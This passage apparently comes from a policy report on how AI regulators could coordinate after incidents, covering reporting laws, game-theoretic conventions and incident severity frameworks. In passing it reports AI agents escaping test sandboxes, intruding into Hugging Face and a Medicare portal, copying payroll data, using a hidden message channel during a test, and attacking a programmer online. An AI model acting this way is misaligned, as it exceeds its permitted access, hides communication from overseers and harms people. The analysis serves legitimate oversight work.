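According to Fischer and Presta, none of the 2026 breakouts clearly met the American state definitions. SB 53 mainly covers death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face or by the intrusion into the Medicare portal. New York and Illinois will use essentially the same definition, so their 72-hour deadline would not have led to a report either.

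The word "clearly" matters because of California's exception for deception. OpenAI's agents used a hidden message channel during a test meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception. A prosecutor could argue that this was enough, but a developer would have strong reason to deny that it materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

The European definition is wider and still uncertain. It includes any breach of Union law that protects fundamental rights, with no minimum number of victims, and it covers harm that a system causes indirectly. The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems gives the example of a doctor who harms a patient after relying on an AI system's wrong analysis (Mondaq, *European Commission Issues Draft Guidance Issued On Serious Incident Reporting*, 2025). Yet the Hugging Face intrusion arguably fits none of the four kinds of harm. The Commission's guidelines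 for general-purpose models do count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but guidelines don't bind courts. Arnold and Llerena concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (July 2026) that information-sharing requirements need to improve.

In the Dublin example from the beginning, the regulators' roles depend on what the agent copied. It copied payroll records, which are personal data, so the developer probably caused a breach of fundamental-rights law and would have to report it to the AI Office. Those responsible for the records would have 72 hours to notify the data protection authority under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. If the agent had copied the firm's source code instead, the data protection authority would have no role, and the AI Office would have to rely on its guidelines or on a finding of serious harm to property.

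Regulators who want to hear about harmless breakouts need either a different definition or a developer willing to report without one.

### Does EU law cover incidents during testing?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a provider puts a model on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". The intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents happened during tests, and OpenAI had never released the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Lawyers and the Commission disagree about how the exclusion applies to these incidents.

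Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that specialists consider the Act inapplicable to these incidents because it concerns models on the market. The Act's provisions on real-world testing give this narrow reading some support. They describe deliberate trials, with a written plan and a national authority that can suspend them. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox is not taking part in a planned trial, so the exception for real-world testing seems a poor fit.

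The Commission reads the Act more broadly. One of its officials said that it would not apply the rules while a model stayed in the test environment, but that they apply once the model leaves it and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has likewise said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. This reading fits the exclusion's purpose, since lawmakers had less reason to regulate experiments that stay in the laboratory. Its weakness is that Article 2(8) depends on when the provider releases the model and does not mention where a test has effects.

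The narrow reading seems much weaker for a model already on sale than for one that nobody has released. Arnold and Llerena report that the Hugging Face agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the European market by July, the exclusion doesn't cover the tests of it, because they came after its release. The same would apply to any released version of Claude. The Commission might then be entitled to ask about part of an incident whose main cause lay outside its authority.

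No court has ruled on whether the AI Office can compel a report about a test, and the Commission has so far found no breach. Until a court rules, regulators would be unwise to assume in an agreement that the Office has this power, and a developer could exploit the doubt by describing more of its work as testing. Other European authorities would still have a role, because the Act requires the tests it excludes to comply with the rest of Union law.

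### What regulators may tell each other

Secrecy rules limit what a regulator can share from the reports it receives. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and the conduct of investigations. They may exchange confidential information with a regulator outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The article preserves their existing rights to exchange information and issue warnings across borders. The AI Office could therefore probably tell a regulator abroad that a model was dangerous, but could not hand over the developer's logs without such an arrangement.

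Confidentiality arrangements would not require the EU to amend the Act, so they may be the easiest improvement to make. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, has named Canada and the United Kingdom as partners for work on model evaluation and AI security. But neither country requires developers to report incidents, so at first most of the confidential reports would come from the EU.

California's list of permitted recipients leaves out foreign regulators, and China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in the country to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Developers can avoid some of these obstacles by sending one report to several regulators at once, or by agreeing in writing that it may be shared. Regulators could ask for that consent on the reporting form.

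### What every regulator could promise today

The authorities in the table have few powers in common. All of them could record an incident that a developer chooses to disclose, name an office to take calls from abroad, ask the developer questions without compelling answers, and discuss public facts with their counterparts. They could also pass on a confidential report if the developer agrees. Britain's and Australia's AI institutes could not join a promise to open a formal investigation, and most of the other authorities could not join a promise to suspend a model.

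Stronger regulators can promise more than this minimum. The next table lists what each could add now and what would require a new law or agreement.

| Regulator | Could add today | Would need new law or a new agreement to |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Demand information, test a model, and restrict or recall one on the EU market | Act with certainty on incidents in testing; enforce a fixed deadline on developers that have not signed the Code; give confidential reports to foreign regulators |
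| California | Sue over late reports; issue subpoenas | Require reports of breakouts that injure nobody; share reports abroad; suspend a model |
| New York and Illinois | Little before January 2027 | Require reports of breakouts that injure nobody |
| US federal government | Use export controls | Require developers to report incidents |
| United Kingdom | Test models with the developer's consent | Compel reports and tests, and act on the results |
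| Australia | Publish guidance | Require reports and create a regulator to receive them |
| China | Inspect or suspend a public AI service | Make clear that breakouts during internal tests are reportable |
| South Korea | Enforce the AI Framework Act | Require developers to report incidents |

Some of these entries will soon be out of date. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027, older models lose their exemption from the European rules that August, and Australia expects its bill the same year. Any promise regulators make to each other based on this list should include a date for reviewing it.

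## Choose a convention that lets regulators act together

A regulator that knows its counterparts' powers must still guess whether and how they will use them after an incident. Nobody can enforce an agreement between regulators, so it lasts only while each finds it worth keeping. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to show when that is likely. Two small games cover most of the problem. In the first, regulators decide whether to restrict a dangerous model, and in the second, who leads the investigation.

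### What makes a convention hold

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they could not arrange it beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Other places would have worked equally well, but people chose the place where they expected the other person to go.

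The philosopher David Lewis built a definition on this idea in *Convention* (1969). A pattern of behaviour in a recurring situation is a convention if almost everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as they do. There must also be another pattern that would have worked if everyone had followed it instead, and all of this must be common knowledge. Lewis gives the example of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Both people got a busy signal if they rang back at the same time, so one had to ring while the other waited. Residents settled on the rule that the original caller rings back.

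If a phone call drops, either person can call back, as long as both know who will. Regulators likewise don't need the best possible rule for dividing up an investigation, because an imperfect rule they all know is more useful than a better one that half of them are still debating.

The mathematician Robert Aumann formalized this idea in 1974 as correlated equilibrium. Suppose a random event, such as a coin toss that everyone can see, determines a suggested action for each player. The suggestions form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by ignoring its suggestion while the others follow theirs, as Aumann (1987) explains in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*. For regulators, the incident replaces the coin toss, and the response table determines each regulator's suggested action.

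### Whether to restrict a model

Suppose regulators A and B both supervise a model involved in a dangerous incident. Each can restrict the model or wait. The payoffs below are illustrative, with A's listed first.

| | B restricts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A waits | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both regulators do best if both restrict, because the model then goes out of use in both places. A regulator that restricts alone gets 0, since it bears the political and legal burden while the model stays available in the other jurisdiction. The regulator that waited gets 3, because it shares in the safety benefit without that burden. If both wait, the danger continues and each gets 2.

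There are two stable outcomes, one where both regulators restrict and one where both wait. If A expects B to restrict, A prefers to restrict as well (4 against 3), and if A expects B to wait, A prefers to wait (2 against 0). Let p be the probability A assigns to B restricting. Restricting is then worth 4p to A on average, and waiting is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restricting is better only if 4p > 2 + p, which means p > 2/3.

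A regulator with no idea what its counterpart will do might put p at 1/2. Restricting is then worth 2 and waiting 2.5, so it waits. Its counterpart makes the same calculation and also waits, although both agree that the model is dangerous and would prefer to restrict it together. Game theorists call waiting the risk-dominant choice because it has the higher expected payoff for a regulator that thinks the other is equally likely to restrict or wait.

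Now suppose A and B publish a rule that they will both restrict any model involved in a certain class of incident. The rule doesn't change the payoffs, but A now only has to predict whether B will follow the rule, not how B will judge the incident. If A thinks there is a 90% chance that B will follow it, restricting has an expected payoff of 3.6 and waiting 2.9. B can make the same calculation about A, and each time both follow the rule, each has more reason to expect the other to follow it again.

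The 2/3 threshold depends on how badly a lone regulator fares. If restricting alone were worth 1 instead of 0, a probability above 1/2 would be enough. Regulators could therefore make cooperation easier by reducing the loss from acting first, for example with a restriction that lapses after two weeks unless the other regulator joins.

### Do regulators have reason to believe each other's promises?

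Aumann pointed out a problem with such agreements in 1990. In the game above, a regulator that plans to wait still wants the other to restrict, because it then gets 3 instead of 2. It would promise to restrict regardless of its plans, so its promise conveys no information. Other economists suspected that people would believe such promises anyway.

Charness (2000) tested the argument in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, using payoffs of 90, 80, 70 and 50 pesetas. These are the restriction game's payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 on a different scale, so a player again needs to believe there is at least a 2/3 chance that their partner will take the risky joint action before taking it themselves. Students in Barcelona played ten rounds, with a new random partner each time. Both partners took the joint action in 21% of pairs without messages, and in 84% when one of them could first send a nonbinding written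 note stating an intention.

In a riskier version of the game, 88% of pairs succeeded if the sender wrote the note before choosing an action, but only 38% did if everyone knew that the sender had already chosen. Regulators may therefore do better to publish their rule well before an incident, because once a regulator has privately decided what to do, its counterparts have more reason to suspect that its statements are self-serving.

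An older experiment, *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992), allowed messages in both directions. Players chose between a safe action worth 800 points and a joint action worth 1,000 points if both took it and nothing otherwise. The joint action was the better bet only if a player thought the partner was at least 80% likely to take it. In the last 11 of each player's 22 rounds, no pair reached the 1,000-point outcome without messages, 53% did when one player sent a message, and 90% did when both did.

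Agranov (2024), in *Communication in stag hunt games*, ran a similar comparison with 136 people online and got the opposite result for two-way messages. The table gives the share of pairs that reached the better joint outcome.

| Experiment | No messages | One player sends | Both send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 0% | 53% | 90% |
| Charness, payoffs as in the restriction game | 21% | 84% | Not tested |
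| Agranov, both players gain | 20% | 90% | 51% |
| Agranov, only one player gains | 2% | 27% | 28% |

All three experiments found that messages help, but they don't settle whether one sender is better than two. Agranov's data suggest that two can be worse because players took the risk only if both had proposed the better outcome. When one player sent a message, 92% of messages proposed that outcome, but when both did, only 62% of pairs proposed it together. If five regulators all have to confirm before any of them acts, one silent office could stop the rest. It may be safer for one designated office to announce the agreed response and for the others to follow it without a round of confirmations.

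Messages achieved little in the version in the table's last row, where the joint outcome had the same total value but only one player gained from reaching it. A country that is home to a developer may likewise gain less from restricting its model than a country that only suffers the harm. Agranov cites earlier work on auctions in which talk alone barely changed prices but had a large effect when bidders could also pay each other. Regulators can't normally pay each other, but they could trade other things, such as letting the regulator that gains less from a restriction lead the investigation.

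Mengesha proposes a public registry to make promises more credible. AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file dated plans, in a standard format, stating what they would do in given scenarios. Some would also post a bond that they would forfeit if they failed to act. A government agency is unlikely to post a bond, but the experiments suggest that a plain statement can be enough where both sides gain. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file detailed plans that they cannot or do not intend to carry out. Regulators could screen out some of these by checking each plan against the filer's legal powers.

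In these experiments, pairs of anonymous people played for small sums. Regulators have reputations to protect, which should make their promises more reliable, but they also answer to ministers who may overrule them.

### Who leads the investigation

In the lead game, A and B agree that somebody must direct the investigation, but each would prefer to do so itself. The payoffs are again illustrative.

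| | B leads | B follows |
|---|---|---|
| A leads | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| A follows | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

If both regulators lead, they issue conflicting orders to the developer, as the prosecutor and the data protection authority might in the Dublin example. If both follow, each assumes the other is handling the incident, and nobody investigates.

Without a convention, neither regulator has a reason to expect the other to follow. The usual prediction is that each leads with a probability q that makes the other indifferent between leading and following. Leading is worth 3(1 − q), because a regulator gains from leading only if the other follows, and following is worth 2q. These are equal when q = 3/5. Both then lead in 36% of incidents and both follow in 16%, so they fail to coordinate in 52%. Each gets 1.2 on average, which is less than the 2 it would get by always following if the other always led.

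A coin toss solves the problem. If A leads on heads and B on tails, each leads half the time and earns 2.5 on average. Nobody has to enforce the result, because the regulator that loses the toss gets 2 by following and 0 by leading anyway. Aumann uses a coin in the same way for this type of game, which economists call the battle of the sexes.

Correlated equilibrium also allows private suggestions. In another of Aumann's games, each player can be bold or cautious. Two cautious players get 6 each, a bold player gets 7 against a cautious one, who gets 2, and two bold players get nothing. A mediator picks one of the three outcomes in which at least one player is cautious, each with probability 1/3, and tells each player only its own part. A player told to be cautious knows that the other is equally likely to be bold or cautious, so it expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from disobeying. A player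 told to be bold knows that the other is cautious, so it also does better to obey. Each earns 5 on average, more than both could earn by taking turns at being bold. The scheme fails if the players tell each other their suggestions, so it suits regulators badly, since they need to share information for other reasons.

Regulators can decide who leads an investigation by using a fact that none of them controls. EU data protection law, for example, assigns the lead according to where a company has its main establishment. The fact must be easy to verify. If the rule gives the lead to the country that suffered "the most harm", each regulator may interpret it in its own favour, and both will lead.

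Both sides can gain from the rule even if it favors one of them. Suppose it gives A the lead in nine incidents out of ten. A then gets 2.9 on average and B gets 2.1, which is still much more than the 1.2 B would get without a rule, so in theory B should accept it.

Experiments suggest that B might not. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) describes a study by Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio in which players could not talk but received a public suggestion that they were free to ignore. A fair and efficient suggestion raised coordination from 40% to 98%. When the suggestion was unfair, players coordinated only 16% of the time, although following it would have served them better than failing to match. A rule that always gives the lead to the developer's home regulator could fail in the same way, because a few countries host nearly all frontier developers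 and regulators elsewhere may consider the rule unfair.

A telephone call between A and B would be a weaker substitute for a rule. *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues) describes a 1989 experiment in which players could announce their intentions before playing a game like this one. Crawford reports that pairs matched 41% of the time without messages, 55% when both announced at once, and 63% with several rounds of announcements. When only one player could speak, they matched 95% of the time, nearly always on the speaker's preferred outcome. In *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* (Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2025), each player had information that the other lacked. About 80% of players revealed it truthfully, and payoffs were again higher when only one side spoke. Two regulators without a rule could therefore gain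 a good deal by agreeing whose announcement counts.

### When being lenient pays

In the restriction game, a regulator prefers to restrict if its counterpart does. This may not be true for a country that hopes to attract AI companies. If B restricts a model and A does not, the developer may move staff and investment to A, and A's businesses keep a tool that their competitors have lost. Suppose the lenient regulator gets 5 instead of 3, while the other payoffs stay the same.

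| | B restricts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A waits | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now does better by waiting whatever B does, since it gets 5 instead of 4 if B restricts and 2 instead of 0 if B waits. B faces the same choice, so both wait and get 2, although restricting together would give each of them 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma. No value of p makes restricting worthwhile, so a published rule fails even if each regulator is certain the other will follow it. Aumann makes the same point about shared signals, since a player in a prisoner's dilemma gains by defecting even when the signal suggests cooperating.

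Promises don't help much either. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma in which one player could send a note first. The sender promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 rounds and kept that promise in 7 of them.

Regulators will face the same problem at the next incident, which gives them a reason to cooperate. Suppose that both restrict each time, but if one ever waits, the other waits in every later incident. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of a point earned at the next incident. It is less than 1 because officials care less about the future than the present and because there may be no next incident. A regulator that always restricts earns 4 + 4d + 4d² + ..., or 4/(1 − d). One that waits earns 5 now and 2 at every later incident, or 5 + 2d/(1 − d). Waiting gains 1 point today and loses 2 at each later incident, so restricting is at least as good if d is 1/3 or more.

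That looks like an easy condition, since regulators dealing with several incidents a year should value the next one at more than a third of the present one. It gets harder to meet when the arrangement is more realistic:

- If the punishment lasts for only one incident, after which both go back to restricting, the discount factor must be at least 1/2.
- If regulators discover the cheating one incident late, the cheat collects the extra point twice, and the discount factor must be at least 0.58.
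- If an official expects to leave office before the next incident, the discount factor may be close to zero.

The threat is also awkward to carry out, because a regulator punishes its counterpart by leaving a dangerous model in use. This harms the regulator's own residents and may breach its legal duty to protect them. It might do better to withhold something else, such as confidential information or a turn at leading.

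Even when the condition holds, regulators need a convention. In the repeated game, it is still stable for both regulators to always wait, because neither gains anything by restricting alone. Suppose the discount factor is 0.8 and A must choose between always waiting and restricting until B waits. With these payoffs, A should choose the second strategy if it thinks the probability that B will do the same is above 2/9, compared with 2/3 in the one-off restriction game. Repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma back into a coordination problem, so a published rule can change what regulators do.

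Outsiders can't easily tell whether regulators face a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma. Joint action is probably a coordination problem when a model threatens everyone, such as a widely available system that helps people build weapons. It may be closer to a prisoner's dilemma when the harm falls mostly abroad and the developer's investment stays in the regulator's own country.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

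Whether countries face a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma can also depend on how much they know about the danger. The climate experiments that Mengesha cites show this most clearly. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) recruited 500 students in Magdeburg and put them in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten cheap chips, at €0.10 each, and up to ten expensive ones, at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer chips than a threshold number, each member lost €15.

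In one version, the threshold was exactly 150 chips. In the other four, a computerised wheel picked it at random from a range centred on 150 after the students had contributed. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding.

The theory predicts that the coordination problem abruptly becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the range of possible thresholds widens beyond about 16 chips. An expensive chip costs a student €1 and returns €0.05, so it is worth buying only if it reduces the student's expected loss by at least €0.95. When the threshold may lie anywhere in a range of 10 chips, one more chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50. In a range of 20 chips it is worth only €0.75, so the student does better to keep the euro, even if everybody else contributes a full share.

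| Threshold | Groups that avoided the loss (of 10) | Average group contribution | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 150.9 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 for certain; the other 6 had a 30–80% chance | 153.5 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 117.4 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 112.9 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 for certain; 1 had a 7% chance | 77.2 | 18% |

Students in every version pledged an average of about 15 chips each, so the pledges were almost no help in predicting the collapse. Regulators could likewise sign the same ambitious statement whether or not they meant to act on it.

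The experiments don't support Mengesha's claim that cooperation also collapses when the consequences of crossing a threshold are uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg's earlier paper, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found that uncertainty about the threshold's location made a difference, but uncertainty about the size of the loss made no real difference. AI regulators, who disagree widely about how bad an AI catastrophe would be, may therefore be able to act together without settling that argument, as long as they agree on which events call for action.

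In the experiment, though, groups that fell short suffered the loss automatically. A response table can set a clear line for action, but a regulator that ignores it loses nothing automatically, and nobody knows how close a given model is to causing a catastrophe. A clear line helps most where regulators already want to act together. Where they don't, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend deliberate enforcement, such as the trade restrictions that supported the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

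### Why sending a notice may not be enough

A rule works only if the incident that triggers it is also common knowledge. Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed that ordinary messages can fail to create common knowledge, however many arrive.

Suppose A learns of a serious incident and its computer automatically emails B. B's computer confirms, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a 1% chance of going missing, and the exchange stops when one does. If there has been an incident, the payoffs are those of the restriction game; otherwise, restricting is a mistake.

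If B has received nothing, there has almost certainly been no incident, so B waits. If A has sent its notice and heard nothing back, either the notice or the confirmation was lost. A lost notice is slightly more likely, because B's computer sends a confirmation only if the notice arrives. A therefore thinks it more likely than not that B knows nothing and will wait. A would restrict only if it were more than 2/3 sure that B would too, so A also waits, even though it knows the incident is real.

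If B has confirmed the notice and heard nothing more, its confirmation has probably gone missing. That would leave A in the position just described, in which A waits, so B waits too. The same reasoning applies after every further email, so two perfectly logical regulators would still do nothing after exchanging fifty confirmations.

Real officials would probably stop reasoning after two or three steps and act. But the early steps are realistic, because a regulator that has sent a warning and heard nothing back has to wonder whether anyone read it. The email about the Medicare breach arrived, but it took days to reach the officials who needed it.

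The trouble arises because one regulator always knows something that the other may not. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way, which makes coordination possible if messages rarely fail. In the restriction game, a regulator that has received the mediator's notice believes its counterpart has probably received it too, with the probability being 1 minus the failure rate. It can safely restrict if fewer than a third of notices fail to arrive.

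The condition gets stricter as the number of regulators grows. Suppose that a restriction works only if five regulators all impose it, and that each has a 10% chance of missing the notice. For a regulator that has read the notice, the chance that the other four have all read it is 66%, just under the 2/3 it needs. If each regulator's chance of missing the notice falls to 5%, that rises to 81%. Having a round-the-clock contact in each office might therefore be enough to make the rule work.

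Meetings can have the same weakness as emails. *Faulty Communication*, which studies variations on Rubinstein's game, finds that coordination can fail when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. AI regulators meet in overlapping groups, such as European boards and bilateral partnerships, and each group may know what its own members will do without knowing what the other groups have decided. At least one channel should therefore reach every regulator at once.

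### When regulators judge the incident separately

Even if every regulator hears about an incident, they may disagree about how serious it is. The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that very small private differences in judgement can stop players in a game from reaching an outcome they all prefer.

Let s be the extra value a regulator gets from restricting because the incident is severe, whether or not its counterpart also restricts. The restriction game is the case where s is 0. If s is above 2, a regulator should restrict even on its own. If both regulators know s exactly, and both know that they do, joint restriction is stable whenever s is 0 or more.

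Now suppose that each regulator estimates s with a small private error and restricts when its estimate is above some cut-off. A regulator whose estimate falls exactly on the cut-off thinks its counterpart's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so it expects its counterpart to restrict with probability 1/2. Restricting is then worth 2 + s on average and waiting is worth 2.5, so the cut-off must be 0.5. When s is between 0 and 0.5, both regulators wait, even though they have measured the danger almost perfectly and would both gain by restricting together.

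Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied the same reasoning to currency crises, in which speculators attack a currency only if they expect others to. They also found that people give a public announcement more weight than its accuracy justifies, because each knows that the others have heard it. A shared classification of an incident can therefore lead regulators to act together when five private assessments would not, but if it is wrong, they will all make the same mistake.

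### A signal that every regulator sees and trusts

Each of these solutions assumes a signal that reaches all the regulators and means the same to each. Aumann proved that players will end up in a correlated equilibrium if it is common knowledge that each chooses what is best given its information. The proof also assumes that they started with the same beliefs, so they disagree only because they have learned different things. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls this assumption controversial, and it seems especially doubtful for regulators from rival countries. An American and a Chinese official could read the same notice from the EU's AI Office differently, one as a safety warning and the other as an attempt to hold back a foreign company.

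Moderate distrust is enough to make the rule fail. Suppose A thinks there is a 70% chance that B trusts the notice, and a 90% chance that B follows the rule if it does. If A expects B to wait otherwise, it puts the chance of B restricting at 63%. That is just below the 2/3 A needs before it will restrict, so A waits. This can happen even if B does trust the notice.

Regulators could reduce such doubts by choosing the sender jointly, or by having two offices from different countries sign each notice. They could also show every recipient the evidence behind the notice, as far as their secrecy rules allow, although most of that evidence will come from the developer, which may misreport it.

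## Sort incidents into classes that all regulators apply alike

Regulators who receive and trust the same notice may still disagree about how serious the incident is. Shared incident classes help only if two regulators with the same facts would independently choose the same class.

### What makes a class usable

Incident classes should depend on facts that officials can observe. An investigator can check server logs to see whether an agent read files without permission. But two officials who agree on what the logs show may still disagree about whether the model meant to cause harm.

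How often people agree depends heavily on what they have to judge. In a small test for *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), an engineer sorted 20 AI failures into six written classes that described causes, and chose the same class as the paper's author every time. Severity seems harder to judge. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), three experts scored how severe the harm from AI responses might be, and only about 19% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between the responses. Across all the qualities they rated, the experts disagreed most about the highest-stakes items. They held different views of what an AI system should do, so clearer wording would probably not have helped much.

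Coders who sorted child-related incidents for *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) also agreed more on the type of harm than on severity. On a random sample of 150 incidents, their agreement was acceptable for the type of harm, but only moderate for the kind of failure and for which incidents to flag as worst cases.

Severity may be easier to judge when the scale refers to actions. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades AI agents by what they did, and three AI models judging with its scale each matched the reference score more than 85% of the time. But when an agent took a harmful step and then a worse one that built on it, all three scored the chain at level 4 instead of 6. Officials could make a similar mistake with the Hugging Face intrusion, which was a long series of steps.

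There should be few classes, because each one adds another boundary to argue about, but they must still separate incidents that need different responses. In the autonomous vehicle data used in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), 96% of incidents fell into the two lowest severity levels, so the levels were of little help in identifying which incidents deserved attention.

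### Eight criteria and three outcomes

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for AI. Assessors work through eight criteria, then escalate the incident if it needs joint international action, send an alert if other countries need information or could offer help, and otherwise discard it.

1. Assessors ask whether an AI system was among the causes. They discard the incident if they are fairly confident that it was not, and keep it while they investigate if they are unsure.
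2. They check whether the incident belongs to an excluded field, such as military use. The authors recommend excluding none.
3. They escalate immediately, even if no harm has occurred, in three situations: a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make up the trained system) and nobody has confirmed containment; or the developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down the system.
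4. They look for recent incidents with the same root cause and assess any cluster as one incident, adding the harms together. The time window is about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for a similar use or group of users, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models.
5. They identify the type of harm from a list of ten, which includes injury, financial loss and loss of privacy, and rate its severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They escalate if any one type reaches 4.
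6. They escalate if harm has occurred in two or more countries. If it is still spreading across borders, they escalate when containing it requires action abroad or when the harm is irreversible, and otherwise send an alert.
7. If the harm has stopped spreading, they escalate when part of it is permanent and has consequences in other countries.
8. They send an alert about a near miss if it could have reached severity 4 and the same failure might affect other developers or countries. They discard whatever remains.

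Assessors rarely know at first how much damage is permanent. Gomez and colleagues tell them to use the worst estimate that fits the first report and revise it later, because downgrading an incident too early may permanently rule out some responses. They also tell assessors to ask in stages whether someone can stop the harmful process, then whether the developer can regain control, restore the technical system, and finally undo the effects on society. Officials may know the first answer within hours, but the last could take years.

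The flowchart's thresholds are adjustable so that governments with different attitudes to risk can all use it. That makes it easier to adopt but less useful as a convention. If one country escalates at severity 3 and another at 4, they can agree on every fact and still respond differently, so regulators would have to set common thresholds as well as common questions.

### What happened with ten real incidents

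Gomez and colleagues then applied the framework to ten incidents, mostly from a public database.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severity 4 |
| Grok's sexualised images | Escalate | Harm in at least twelve countries |
| Chatbot users with signs of mania, psychosis or suicidal thoughts | Escalate | Harm across borders, including deaths |
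| Influence campaign run by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Combined severity 4 to 5 |
| Russian propaganda planted online to enter AI training data | Escalate | Combined severity 4 to 5 |
| Exposed database of accounts for AI agents | Alert | Near miss that could have reached severity 4 to 5 |
| AI agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Could become severe if many agents did it |
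| Alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Military use |
| Canadian school shooting, after OpenAI had not alerted police to violent chats | Discard | AI was not a cause |

Five incidents led to escalation, two to alerts and three to no action. These proportions are weak evidence of how often real incidents would need escalation, because the team chose varied and difficult cases. Two of the cases also overlap, since the planted propaganda was part of the Russian influence campaign.

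The discarded cases are more informative. The military case was probably the most severe of the ten. Reviewers allegedly spent as little as 20 seconds on each target, which Israel's military disputes. The paper discards the case under a military exclusion, although its own second criterion excludes no field, and suggests a route for referring such cases elsewhere. The ricin case would have gone straight to escalation if investigators had confirmed that a model helped, so the paper raises the option of adding a status for suspected weapons cases that await investigation. In the Canadian case, OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's chats, but the company judged that they fell short of its threshold for telling the police. A framework designed to identify harm caused by AI has no clear place for a developer's failure to pass on a warning.

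The scores were also inconsistent. The team rated the combined Grok images at severity 3 in its results and at 4 to 5 in its discussion, and its scores for the chatbot case vary similarly. This changed neither outcome, because both harms had crossed borders, which led to escalation at the sixth criterion. But the inconsistency would matter if regulators tied each severity level to a different response.

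In this walkthrough, the framework's designers chose the incidents, gathered the facts and did the scoring themselves. The exercise therefore shows which questions are hard to answer, but not whether regulators in different countries would answer them alike. A better test would have several regulators score the same case files independently and then compare their answers.

### Precedents from nuclear safety, the OECD and finance

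The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale in 1990. It has seven levels, from "anomaly" to "major accident", each roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Assessors consider failures of safety barriers as well as harm to people and the environment, so an event that hurt nobody can still receive a rating.

Nuclear regulators warn each other about an accident without waiting for its rating. Gomez and colleagues note that a separate 1986 convention requires a country to notify the IAEA of any accident whose radiation could cross a border, however mild the effects at home. The rating scale is mainly for explaining events to the public. Keeping warnings separate from ratings is sensible, since ratings change as facts emerge. Japan rated the Fukushima accident at 4, then 5, and finally 7 a month after it began. AI regulators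 could likewise use a simple test to decide whether to send the first notice, such as whether the system reached anything outside the developer, and assign the class afterwards.

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* lists 29 criteria for describing an incident and lets each country decide how to respond under its own law. The OECD's policy database lists the framework as active and non-binding (*Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*, 2025). Regulators need comparable facts before they can classify incidents alike, but two regulators can complete identical forms and still disagree about severity. Twenty-nine criteria may be too many for a first notice, so regulators could ask only the few questions that determine the class in the first hours and use all the criteria for the full report.

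The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at financial firms, relies more on numbers. According to Gomez and colleagues, firms judge an incident by the number of clients affected, its duration, its geographical spread, data losses, economic impact and the importance of the service. The thresholds for a "major" incident include more than 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours and a cost of more than €100,000.

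DORA also requires firms to treat several small incidents as one major incident if they have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria within six months. Suppose a faulty server interrupts a large bank's payments five times and affects 30,000 different clients each time. Each interruption falls below the client threshold, but together they affect 150,000 clients, which exceeds it. Firms must check for such patterns every month.

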